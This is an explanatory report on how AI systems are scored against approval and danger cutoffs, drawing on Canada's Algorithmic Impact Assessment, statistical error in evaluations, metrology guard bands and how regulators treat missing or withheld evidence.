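# Numerical cutoffs in AI risk approval: near misses, missing evidence and score manipulation

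## How AI systems are sorted by scores and cutoffs

Governments and companies often decide how to treat an AI system by scoring evidence about it and comparing the score with a fixed cutoff. A Canadian government department that wants software to sort benefit claims fills in a scored questionnaire. A company that has trained a new language model tests it for dangerous skills and compares the results with levels it set beforehand. The outcome determines, for example, whether an outside expert has to review the system and how senior an official has to approve it.

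In these decisions, a scoring method turns evidence (test results, documents and answers to questions) into a score. The cutoff is the score at which the decision changes. Many schemes have several cutoffs, which divide the scale into tiers. Each tier is a risk class with its own duties or safeguards.

Suppose a regulator will approve a program that looks for tumours in scans only if it finds at least 90 percent of them. The developer runs it on 1,000 scans, each with one known tumour, and it finds 890. The scans and the results are the evidence, 89 percent is the score, and 90 percent is the cutoff. Because the score is below the cutoff, the regulator rejects the program. The final comparison is arithmetic, but people chose the scans and the cutoff.

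### Requirement, danger and coverage cutoffs

The tumour program faces a requirement cutoff, a score that a system must reach to be approved. Its score of 89 percent is a near miss, a measured result just on the unfavourable side of such a cutoff.

By contrast, developers are glad to score just below a danger cutoff, the level of hazardous capability or risk above which they must add stronger safeguards. They are also glad to fall just below a coverage cutoff, which determines whether a rule applies at all. The EU's AI Act sets one for general-purpose models at $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations of training.

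| Kind of cutoff | What it decides | What a score just below it means |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Whether the system is good enough to approve | Bad news: a near miss |
| Danger | Whether the developer must add stronger safeguards | Good news: the lighter safeguards suffice |
| Coverage | Whether the rule applies at all | Good news: the rule does not apply |

People easily lose track of this because they use the same words ("just under the threshold") for all three. It also changes the effect of errors, since a test that reads too high helps the developer at a requirement cutoff but hurts it at a danger cutoff.

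### What the number measures: compute, capability or risk

For the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier AI, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three quantities that a cutoff can refer to. They give each one a different job. (They write "threshold" where this report otherwise has "cutoff".)

Compute thresholds are cutoffs on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Developers can measure training compute easily and forecast it before training starts, which makes it a reasonable basis for a coverage cutoff, in the terms above. But it is a poor guide to harm, so it makes a bad danger cutoff. Koessler and colleagues want regulators to use it only as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look and some precautionary security. They explicitly reject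 using it to decide whether a company may go ahead with something risky.

Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, such as how much it could help someone trying to acquire a biological weapon. Capability is closer to harm than compute is, but it is still a proxy, because harm also depends on how many malicious people have access, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues see capability thresholds as the key trigger for extra safety measures, including fast ones like pausing. Most safety frameworks published by AI companies work this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes their central device as the "if-then commitment", in which a specific response follows if a model reaches a predefined capability level.

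Risk thresholds are defined by harm itself, as a combination of likelihood and severity. Other industries have used them for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require operators to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which typically means reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

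In principle a risk threshold is the right thing to base a safety decision on. The trouble is the estimate that goes into it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show what one involves for cyberattacks. For each route of attack they compute

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts per year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ the harm per success. They do this with and without AI assistance, take the difference, and add up the differences across routes. The best-supported input is the worldwide cost of cybercrime without AI, about $500 billion a year, and even there the 90 percent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The success probabilities, the attack volumes and the effect of different release conditions are the researchers' own illustrative values. An estimate like that can show which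 assumptions matter. It can't tell anyone whether a model sits 3 percent above or below a limit. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, make the same point about rare catastrophes in general: the estimates may suggest a very broad plausible range and no clear line.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first define how much risk is too much, then use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. One reason they give for defining a risk limit is that a company that has already built a model has strong incentives to find its risk acceptable, and a limit fixed in advance makes that harder. They concede that a fixed limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low risk estimate. This is one of their reasons for letting risk thresholds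 inform decisions without determining them.

In practice, the middle step, from tolerated risk to capability level, seems to be the weak one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 16 percent for setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But the review found no explicit link between that definition and the capability thresholds OpenAI acts on.

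### Three possible findings

Whoever compares a system with a cutoff can come back with one of three findings: the system meets the cutoff, it does not meet it, or the available evidence cannot settle the question. ("Meets" is the unwelcome finding at a danger cutoff, where it means the model has reached the hazardous level.)

A finding of "cannot be determined" describes the evidence and leaves open whether the system is good or bad. Suppose the tumour program's developer never tested it on scans from children, and the regulator requires 90 percent there as well. The program then has no score for children, which is different from a score of zero or 89. Likewise, a company that skips a test for biological-weapons skills has no alarming result on file, but it hasn't learned whether its model has those skills.

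Sometimes there is too little evidence to set a cutoff. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological risk, they found the evidence too thin to support any number, so they reported which evidence was missing instead of proposing one. A scheme still needs a rule for whether to wait, refuse, or proceed with precautions in such cases. Many schemes, including Canada's, have no way to record such a finding and convert every gap in the evidence into points.

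### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government has required scored assessments of its own automated systems since its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019. The directive covers software that makes or supports administrative decisions about people, such as whether they receive visas or unemployment benefits. The Treasury Board Secretariat, the central agency that runs the scheme, publishes the scoring rules in full, so this is an unusually good example of how a score determines which duties apply.

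A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and publishes the final result. The current version has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page (May 2026).

The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Questions about data (whether the system uses personal information, how sensitive it is and where it comes from) can contribute 55 points. That is slightly more than the 52 points for questions about impact, which include the effects on people's rights, health and income. The mitigation answers add up separately to at most 77 points, for measures such as consulting outside groups, keeping audit trails and giving people a way to challenge a decision.

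If the mitigation score is below 80 percent of its maximum, the raw impact score stands. If it is 80 percent or more, the department deducts 15 percent from the raw impact score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum impact score, places the project in one of four levels, which determines the duties that apply. The table lists some of these duties from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as amended in April 2023.

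| Level | Score | Expert review before launch | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | Deputy head (the department's top official) |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board (a cabinet committee) |

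Departments could also meet the review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the directive again on 24 June 2025 to strengthen testing, transparency and the accountability of senior officials, so details may differ now. Higher levels still require stricter expert review and more human involvement.

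A project with 98 of the 169 risk points scores 58 percent. If its mitigation answers earn 61 of 77 points (79 percent), the deduction does not apply and the project is Level III. With one more mitigation point, it has 62 points (just over 80 percent), so its score falls to 58 × 0.85 = 49.3 percent and the project is Level II. Under the 2023 duties, the department then no longer needs a human to make the final decision or the deputy head to approve the system.

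One answer can do this. In a version of the questionnaire from around 2023, completing a privacy assessment was worth a single point.

(The calculation assumes that deducting 15 percent means multiplying by 0.85, which is the natural reading. Subtracting 15 percentage points would give 43, also Level II. For a project at 62 percent the choice would matter: 52.7 is Level III and 47 is Level II.)

The tool therefore contains two kinds of cutoff. The boundaries at 25, 50 and 75 percent work like danger cutoffs, where a department wants to score just below the line. The 80 percent line for mitigation is a requirement cutoff, so 79 percent is a near miss. The project in the example gets no reduction in level for its first 61 mitigation points, the full reduction at the 62nd, and no further reduction for the remaining 15.

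The deduction's effect also depends on the raw score. It moves a project from Level III to Level II only if the raw score is below about 59 percent, since 50 ÷ 0.85 is 58.8. A project at 65 percent with equally good mitigation drops to 55.3 percent and keeps every Level III duty. By the same arithmetic, Level II can become Level I only for raw scores from 26 to about 29 percent, and Level IV can become Level III only from 76 to about 88 percent. The published rules do not explain why good safeguards should count for more in those bands than elsewhere.

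Two Canadian assessments show that a system's level depends on the scale as well as its score. Employment and Social Development Canada, which runs the country's unemployment insurance, built machine learning models to sort requests for recalculating old claims by predicting whether each benefit would rise, fall or stay the same. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one such model, made with version 0.9.1 of the tool, show 27 points and Level II, which required expert review and public notice. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a very similar model, made with version 0.10.0, show 30 points and Level I, which required neither. Neither project had enough mitigation points for the deduction.

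The higher score, 30 points, fell in the lower tier because the maximum had increased. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool page lists a maximum of 126 risk points, which makes 30 points 23.8 percent. For 27 points to exceed 25 percent, the maximum in version 0.9.1 must have been under 108. The questions had also changed, so the two totals are not strictly comparable. Still, a revision to the questionnaire seems to have affected these two tiers more than any difference between the models did.

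Officials who don't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it is lenient for risk questions, because an unknown answer gets the same score as a confirmed low-risk one. The tool always returns a level, and someone who sees only the level cannot tell how much it depends on unknown answers.

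### Why regulators use numbers anyway

Scores and cutoffs are attractive partly because they are predictable. A Canadian department can work out its level before it builds anything, and plan for the reviews and approvals that come with it. Dawn Hall, an adviser at the Treasury Board Secretariat, told Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, that the scoring is an important way to match the strictness of the requirements to the risk of the system. Scores also help with equal treatment, since two departments that give the same answers to the same version of the form get the same level, regardless of who the officials are or how well they argue. Counting training operations or filling in an online form also takes far less work than modelling every way a system might hurt someone.

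When regulators rely on scores, they mainly lose context, and they are also somewhat less open about where they used judgement. The Secretariat sets the points for each question by weighing its significance against the other questions, which is sensible, but an outsider can't check this weighting from the total. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) criticises the Canadian scoring because some scores appear contradictory and point ranges differ between questions with no stated criteria. Departments also score themselves, and Kaye warns that errors in such scores, and misreadings of them, can create further risks.

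Some harms are never counted in a score. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the published assessment of Canada's visa triage system with applicants' Reddit posts. Waiting and uncertainty weighed heavily on the applicants, and the researchers concluded that the assessment did not adequately capture either. Most of the assessment's questions have predefined answers, often yes or no or a point on a scale, which makes it hard to record what months of uncertainty are like for a family.

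Raman and colleagues accept losses of this kind and argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds, because they think waiting for better data means having no limits in the meantime. But they add the condition that a cutoff should include a margin of safety wide enough to cover the uncertainty in the estimate, and the Canadian boundaries do not meet this condition.

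## How measurement error affects a score near the cutoff

The tumour program that found 890 of 1,000 tumours would probably find a different number in the next thousand scans. A program that finds 90 percent of tumours in the long run, and so deserves approval, still scores 89 percent or lower on about one in six tests of this size, so some near misses are due only to chance in which scans were chosen.

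Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. A model's average over the whole pool is its true rate, and the score is an estimate of that rate. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the typical size of the error, known as the standard error, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of right answers and $n$ the number of questions. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. For the tumour program the standard error is about 1 percentage point. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 87.1 to 90.9 percent, so it includes the cutoff of 90.

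All this assumes that the decision is about the pool. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish "benchmark accuracy", performance on one fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on all similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it allows for the choice of questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work. An approval normally concerns generalized accuracy, since the next patient's scan won't be in the test set.

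The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage gets most of them wrong. When Miller accounted for such groups, the standard error roughly tripled on one reading test and nearly doubled on a set of maths problems translated into several languages.

Language models also add some randomness to a score, because they usually pick their words partly by chance. Two scores from the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing test results. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this part of the error. Keeping only the best run is a form of manipulation. In an example where Miller assumes that question difficulty is spread evenly, four answers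 per question halve the variance, which is the square of the standard error. Further repeats can bring the total reduction to at most two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

### A score of 78.5 against a danger cutoff of 80

Suppose a developer must add stronger safeguards to any model that can answer at least 80 percent of a pool of questions about attacking computer networks. The developer tests a model on 200 questions drawn from the pool, and it answers 157 correctly, or 78.5 percent. That score is below the cutoff, but the model might still be able to answer at least 80 percent of the full pool.

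The standard error is 2.9 points and the 95 percent interval runs from about 73 to 84, so the true rate could well be above 80. Estimating how likely that is requires an assumption about what the developer believed before the test. The simplest is a flat prior, which treats every true rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, give the resulting formula: after $s$ right answers and $f$ wrong ones, the true rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+f$, here 158 and 44. The probability that the true rate is at least 80 percent is then about 28 percent, or 30 percent using a normal approximation. Someone who knows that last month's version of the model scored 60 could reasonably start from a different prior and get a lower probability.

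(Bowyer and colleagues mainly warn about smaller tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time. If a model gets every question right, the standard formula even gives an interval of zero width. They recommend the Wilson interval or one based on the Beta distribution. For 157 out of 200 the Wilson interval is about 72 to 84, so the choice hardly matters here.)

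Ruling out the danger is a stricter test than scoring below 80 percent. At one-sided 95 percent confidence, the score plus 1.645 standard errors has to be below the cutoff. With 200 questions, the highest score that passes is about 75 percent, or 149 to 150 right answers depending on the formula. The model got seven or eight more right than that.

A longer test would help, but it has to be much longer. To separate 78.5 from 80, the developer needs

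$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.785 \times 0.215}{0.015^2} \approx 2{,}000$$

questions. Even this assumes that the longer test gives 78.5 again. If 78.5 is the true rate, the new score will be higher about half the time, so 2,000 questions offer only an even chance of ruling out the danger. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 4,500.

### Errors that more questions do not reduce

With 20,000 questions, the standard error would shrink to 0.3 points, but the score could still be off by ten points. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) lists three things a tester needs to draw conclusions about real use: enough data, test inputs that resemble real inputs, and results that hold beyond the specific items in the test. The standard error addresses only the first. Kaur also points out that a measured rate depends on the whole procedure, so changing the prompts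 or the scoring rule changes the number even though the model stays the same.

Weak elicitation means failing to draw out everything a model can do. The model may run out of time, refuse to answer, or lack a tool that a real user would have. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested one cause by giving six models much larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added 11.7 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gain was just 0.3 points on a medical benchmark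 and on one of two software benchmarks, so testers can't add a standard correction to every score.

McFadyen and colleagues also tested ten models on 71 hacking challenges. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their final scores are lower bounds on what they can do. Tests that keep a small token budget set some years ago increasingly underestimate ability, because newer models make better use of large budgets.

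Weak elicitation does the most harm at a danger cutoff, because it makes a dangerous model look safe. A twelve-point gain from better elicitation would be eight times the 1.5 points that separate the model in the example from its cutoff. The developer has a strong reason to find and fix weak elicitation at a requirement cutoff, where it would prevent approval, but not at a danger cutoff.

Leaked test items usually raise scores, because a model that saw the questions and answers in training may be reciting them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some public base models (models before their later training) write out complete test questions, with options and answers, that appear nowhere in their input. The paper estimates the effect at 1.3 to 16.6 points across four such models, averaged over a suite of benchmarks.

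One test can have errors in both directions. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was once the standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called it increasingly contaminated and recommended a replacement. OpenAI had also audited the problems that models often failed, about 27.6 percent of the set, and found that at least 59.4 percent of those, or at least 16 percent of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. Contamination from leaks raised the scores and faulty tests lowered them, and nobody can assume that the two effects cancelled out.

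Some tests do not represent real use. A tumour program may do well on clear scans from one hospital and badly on scans from another's older machines. Kaur compares this with drug trials, where an easily measured proxy supports a claim about patients' health only if it predicts health in the population that will take the drug. Testing ten thousand more scans from the first hospital would narrow the interval around the score, but the score would still be wrong for the second hospital. The interval also gives no bound on performance for kinds of input that nobody tested.

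So the interval of 73 to 84 covers only random sampling error. To state the full uncertainty, a tester has to add an allowance for the other errors and use judgement to decide its size.

### Decision rules from metrology

Laboratories face a similar problem when they check a part or a water sample against a limit, and metrology, the science of measurement, has rules for it. The main reference is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide that the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) publishes jointly with other international bodies. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, turns that guide into practical advice.

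Both documents double the standard uncertainty $u$ to get the expanded uncertainty $U = 2u$. For a test score with no other errors, $u$ is the standard error. A decision rule then sets an acceptance point $A$, which may differ from the cutoff $T$.

Under simple acceptance, $A = T$ and the decision depends only on the measured value. If that value lies right at the cutoff, the chance that the true value is on the wrong side can be as high as 50 percent. Metrologists also call simple acceptance "shared risk", because both parties accept the consequences of mistakes. A larger sample doesn't make the decision reliable for a system whose true value is exactly at the cutoff. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), a paper on manufacturing, shows that the chance of accepting such an item tends to one half as the sample grows. A larger sample does narrow the range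 of true values for which the decision is close to a coin flip.

Guarded acceptance puts a guard band of width $w$ between the cutoff and the acceptance point. For an upper limit,

$$A = T - w, \qquad w = rU$$

With the common choice $r = 1$, an accepted item has at most a 2.3 percent chance of actually being over the limit, and the chance is that high only when the measured value is exactly $A$.

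Guarded rejection moves the acceptance point past the cutoff when a decision-maker wants clear evidence before acting against someone. OIML gives the example of a radar gun with a standard uncertainty of 2 percent. To be 99.9 percent sure that a driver exceeded a limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only if the gun reads about 107 km/h or more.

The table applies these rules to a cutoff of 80 percent, with $u$ held at 2.9 points. The guard bands and most of the risk limits come from ILAC.

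| Rule | Guard band | Chance that an accepted case is on the wrong side | Danger cutoff: clear the model below | Requirement cutoff: approve the system above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance | 1.5 $U$ | Under 0.16% | 71.3 | 88.7 |
| Guarded acceptance | $U$ | Under 2.5% | 74.2 | 85.8 |
| Guarded acceptance | 0.83 $U$ | Under 5% | 75.2 | 84.8 |
| Simple acceptance | 0 | Up to 50% | 80 | 80 |
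| Guarded rejection | −$U$ | Up to about 98% (wrong refusals: under 2.5%) | 85.8 | 74.2 |

The last two columns mirror each other because the guard band for safe acceptance lies below a danger cutoff, which is an upper limit, and above a requirement cutoff, which is a lower limit. Suppose a defensive tool must score at least 80 on a cybersecurity test to win approval, and a public chatbot must stay below 80 on the same test to keep its lighter safeguards. With a guard band of $U$, a model that scores 80 is refused as a tool and also fails to qualify for lighter safeguards as a chatbot. These decisions are consistent because each needs evidence for a different claim.

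Guard bands lead inspectors to reject more good items. In an OIML example, a factory's resistors meet their specification 90 percent of the time. With a narrow guard band of a quarter of $U$, inspectors accept on average 84 resistors from a batch of 100, including one bad one, and reject 16, including seven good ones. Widening the band reduces the number of bad resistors accepted but increases the number of good ones rejected.

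The factory can calculate these averages because it knows how its resistors vary. A developer with one new model has much less information, so the relevant figure is usually the risk for that model and score, as in the table.

Laboratories can report more than pass or fail. ILAC describes a scheme with four outcomes, in which a result within the limit but inside the guard band is a "conditional pass" and one just beyond the limit is a "conditional fail". The model at 78.5 would get a conditional pass. "Conditional" here describes the strength of the evidence and doesn't imply a list of defects to fix. ILAC also expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before anyone measures, since the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with a wider one.

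### When one kind of mistake costs more

How wide should the band be? Let $q$ be the probability, given the score, that the system is on the wrong side of the cutoff. Let $C_A$ be the cost of a false approval and $C_R$ the cost of a false refusal. Approving has an expected cost of $qC_A$ and refusing has an expected cost of $(1-q)C_R$. Approving is the cheaper choice when

$$q < \frac{1}{1+k}, \qquad k = \frac{C_A}{C_R}$$

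If both mistakes cost the same, $k$ is 1 and the decision-maker should approve whenever $q$ is below one half, which is simple acceptance. If a false approval costs 19 times as much, $q$ has to be below 5 percent. With normally distributed errors, the width of the guard band is

$$w = u\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{k}{1+k}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard uncertainties. For the danger cutoff of 80, the acceptance point is about 76.3 when $k$ is 9, 75.2 when it is 19 and 73.2 when it is 99.

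The formula can also be used to infer how a laboratory weighs the two errors from the decision rule it uses. A laboratory that adopts the usual band of $U$ acts as if a false acceptance were about 43 times as bad as a false rejection, whether or not anyone there has compared the two. For the model at 78.5, $q$ is a little under 0.3, so treating it as safe makes sense only if a false acceptance is less than about two and a half times as bad as a false rejection. That is hard to defend when a false acceptance leaves a model with hazardous skills under light safeguards and a false rejection leads to some unnecessary security work.

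Caution is not always the less harmful choice, though. If the alternative to the tumour program is no screening at all, refusing a good program also leads to deaths, and $k$ could be close to 1 or below it. When $k$ is below 1, the formula gives a negative $w$, which is guarded rejection. The same danger cutoff can also call for different bands in different decisions. A regulator deciding whether to fine a company for crossing the cutoff should, like the police with the radar gun, require strong evidence that it was crossed, while a regulator deciding whether a release is safe should require strong evidence that it was not.

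The derivation crudely assumes that every model beyond the cutoff is equally harmful to approve. A model at 80.1 is hardly more dangerous than one at 79.9, and the harm from a mistake presumably grows with the model's distance from the cutoff. OIML treats the choice of acceptance points as a business or policy decision, and for AI the estimates of harm are likely to be rough. Still, if a regulator has to write down a value for $k$, others can challenge it.

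### The objection that a guard band only moves the cutoff

A sceptic might object that clearing only models that score below 75.2, when the official cutoff is 80, has the same effect as a cutoff of 75.2, so the rule could simply use 75.2.

The sceptic is right about a single test of fixed length, but the difference appears when the quality of the test varies. At one-sided 95 percent confidence, the acceptance point is about 75 with 200 questions, 77.6 with 800 and 78.5 with 2,000. A model whose true rate is 76, safely under the cutoff, has about a 40 percent chance of clearance with 200 questions and over 99 percent with 2,000. A developer with a good model therefore gains by paying for a better test. A fixed cutoff of 75.2 would remove that incentive, because a longer, more accurate test would only make this model more certain to fail.

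Under simple acceptance, a developer can benefit from a less precise test. A model with a true rate of 83 should not pass, but it scores below 80 and passes about 11 percent of the time on a 200-question test and about 22 percent of the time on a 50-question test, so its developer would prefer the shorter one. With the guard band, the model passes the shorter test less than 2 percent of the time.

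Moving an acceptance point reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, whereas better measurement reduces both. In one OIML example with no guard band, cutting the measurement uncertainty to a fifth lowers the risk of false acceptance from about 0.1 to 0.04 percent and the risk of false rejection from about 1.5 to 0.07 percent.

A more serious difficulty is that developers benefit from stating a small uncertainty, even if the true one is larger. OIML's guide assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every known significant systematic error. A developer who ignores groups of related questions, or makes no allowance for weak elicitation, reports a smaller $u$ and gets a narrower band. According to ILAC, the World Anti-Doping Agency calculates its guard band from the largest uncertainty it permits, so the band is the same for every laboratory. In legal metrology, regulators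 often set a maximum uncertainty and then use simple acceptance. An AI regulator could likewise prescribe a minimum number of questions and a minimum token budget, and fix the band itself. This would remove the benefit of understating errors, but also the benefit of testing beyond the minimum.

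## How missing evidence differs from a low score

A guard band, which allows for chance error in the tests a developer has run, does not account for missing tests.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, apply for approval under a rule that requires a system to pass 80 percent of 1,000 planned tests. Alder runs all 1,000 and passes 790, or 79 percent. Birch runs only 900 and passes 738, or 82 percent. Birch reports the higher score, but the regulator knows less about its system. Alder has a near miss, while Birch could be on either side of the cutoff, depending on the 100 tests it didn't run.

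### Worst-case bounds

If Birch's system would fail all 100 missing tests, its full pass rate is 738 out of 1,000, or 73.8 percent. If it would pass them all, the rate is 83.8 percent. In general, if a system passes a share $r$ of the tests it takes and a share $m$ of the planned tests is missing, then

$$r(1-m) \;\le\; \text{full pass rate} \;\le\; r(1-m) + m$$

These are worst-case bounds, a method that economists associate with Charles Manski. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, points out that data alone never settle a question about a population, because every inference also needs assumptions. The bounds show what the regulator can conclude from the data while assuming nothing about the missing part. The gap between them equals the missing share, here 10 points. *Partial Identification*, a set of lecture slides on the method, gives the example of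 houses that never come up for sale. One bound is calculated as if all of them would have sold, and the other as if none would.

To report 82 percent as the full rate, Birch has to assume that the missing tests would have gone like the others. Statisticians call such results "missing at random". The 900 results can't confirm this assumption, but the regulator can work out how wrong it would have to be to put the full rate below 80 percent. Birch needs 62 passes from the missing 100 to reach that cutoff. The regulator can safely assume that many if a power cut wiped out a random batch, but not if Birch left the hardest tests until last and then ran out of time.

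Worst-case bounds differ from a confidence interval for sampling error. The interval narrows as the test gets longer, but the width of the bounds depends on the share of tests skipped, so a company that skips 10,000 of 100,000 tests has bounds as wide as Birch's. Birch's range of 73.8 to 83.8 covers only the 1,000 planned tests, and sampling error adds further uncertainty about the wider pool they came from.

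When the pass rate on the completed tests is higher, more tests can be missing without the lower bound falling below 80 percent. The lower bound counts every missing test as a failure, so it stays at or above 80 percent as long as the missing share is at most $1 - 0.8/r$, where $r$ is the pass rate on the completed tests. Out of 1,000 tests, about 24 can be missing if $r$ is 82 percent, and about 158 if $r$ is 95 percent.

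A regulator who ignored missing results would reward developers for discarding failed tests. Alder could discard 13 of its failures and report 790 out of 987, just over 80 percent. This would gain it nothing under a rule based on the lower bound, which would stay at 79 percent. At a danger cutoff, the upper bound matters instead, and results like Birch's would not rule out a score of 80. Canada's questionnaire gives unknown answers to risk questions the lowest score, so in effect it reports the most favourable end of the range as the result.

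(The lower bound is a poor way to rank systems, though. It puts Birch at 73.8 and Alder at 79, even though Birch's system may well be the better one.)

Jiang and Ding (2018) note in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* that bounds without assumptions are often too wide to be useful. They narrow the bounds by using the recorded reason each value is missing, and apply the method to a study of HIV prevalence in Malawi. The same idea works for Birch. Suppose 90 of its missing results were lost in the power cut and Birch chose to skip the other 10. If the regulator assumes the usual 82 percent for the 90 and nothing about the 10, the range shrinks to between 81.2 and 82.2 percent, and Birch passes. If the power cut took only 10 and Birch skipped 90, the range is 74.6 to 83.6 percent, and the regulator can't tell whether Birch passes. So the regulator needs to know why each result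 is missing as well as how many are.

### Why a result may be missing

| Reason | What the gap tells the regulator | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ran the test | Little, unless the developer chose which tests to skip | The test itself, by a deadline |
| Nobody can run the test | Nothing about this system in particular | Indirect evidence, or a permission limited to what the developer can test |
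| The developer withholds the result | Possibly bad news | Access for an independent reviewer |
| The test has become too easy | The system is beyond the range that the test can measure | A harder test or another kind of evidence |

When a program can't be tested on some users, limiting its approval to the others often works well. For example, if too few children have a certain type of tumour to test the program on them, a regulator can approve it for adults only.

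Tests that have become too easy cause the most trouble at cutoffs for dangerous skills. Failing an easy hacking test is decent evidence that a model lacks harder hacking skills. Once models score near 100 percent, the test is "saturated" and can neither rule out dangerous skills nor show that a model has them.

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. The company wanted to show that the model could not automate AI research, but the model had saturated most of its tests for autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The key question asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available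 answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so employees had to give the same answer whether they thought the chance was 1 percent or 45 percent.

Five of the 16 employees surveyed initially chose something other than "unlikely", and Anthropic asked them to clarify. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant problem in its original review, and proposed reporting fifteen answers below 50 percent and one without a direct answer. One answer in 16 wouldn't change much, but Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

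METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence from its own tests of the model and from several months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. The lack of reports is also a kind of missing evidence, but here it is some evidence of low risk because so many people were using the model that somebody would probably have noticed.

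When a developer withholds a result, a reviewer who has seen it can still tell the public whether it mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from what the text notes. A less demanding method is to ask the developer specific questions. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results for GPT-5 were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The first method depends on trust in the reviewer, and the second on trust in the developer's answers.

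### When a regulator can read silence as bad news

A developer who withholds a result usually knows what it is. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed why a buyer may assume the worst when a seller withholds information. The same argument applies to regulators and developers if every developer has a score and everyone knows this, developers can hide a score but not fake one, publishing is free, and a developer gains from every extra point in the regulator's estimate of its score.

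With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the argument runs as follows.

1. If every developer stays silent, the regulator's best estimate for each is the average, 50. Developers with more than 50 do better by publishing, so they publish.
2. The regulator now knows that a silent developer has at most 50 and lowers the estimate to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 publish.
3. The estimate drops to 12.5, more developers publish, and so on.

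This process, which economists call unravelling, stops only when every developer except the worst has published and the regulator treats an unpublished score as zero. If Birch had results for its 100 missing tests and could publish them one by one, it would publish every pass. The regulator could then infer that the unpublished results were failures, and 73.8 percent would be the best estimate of Birch's pass rate as well as the lower bound.

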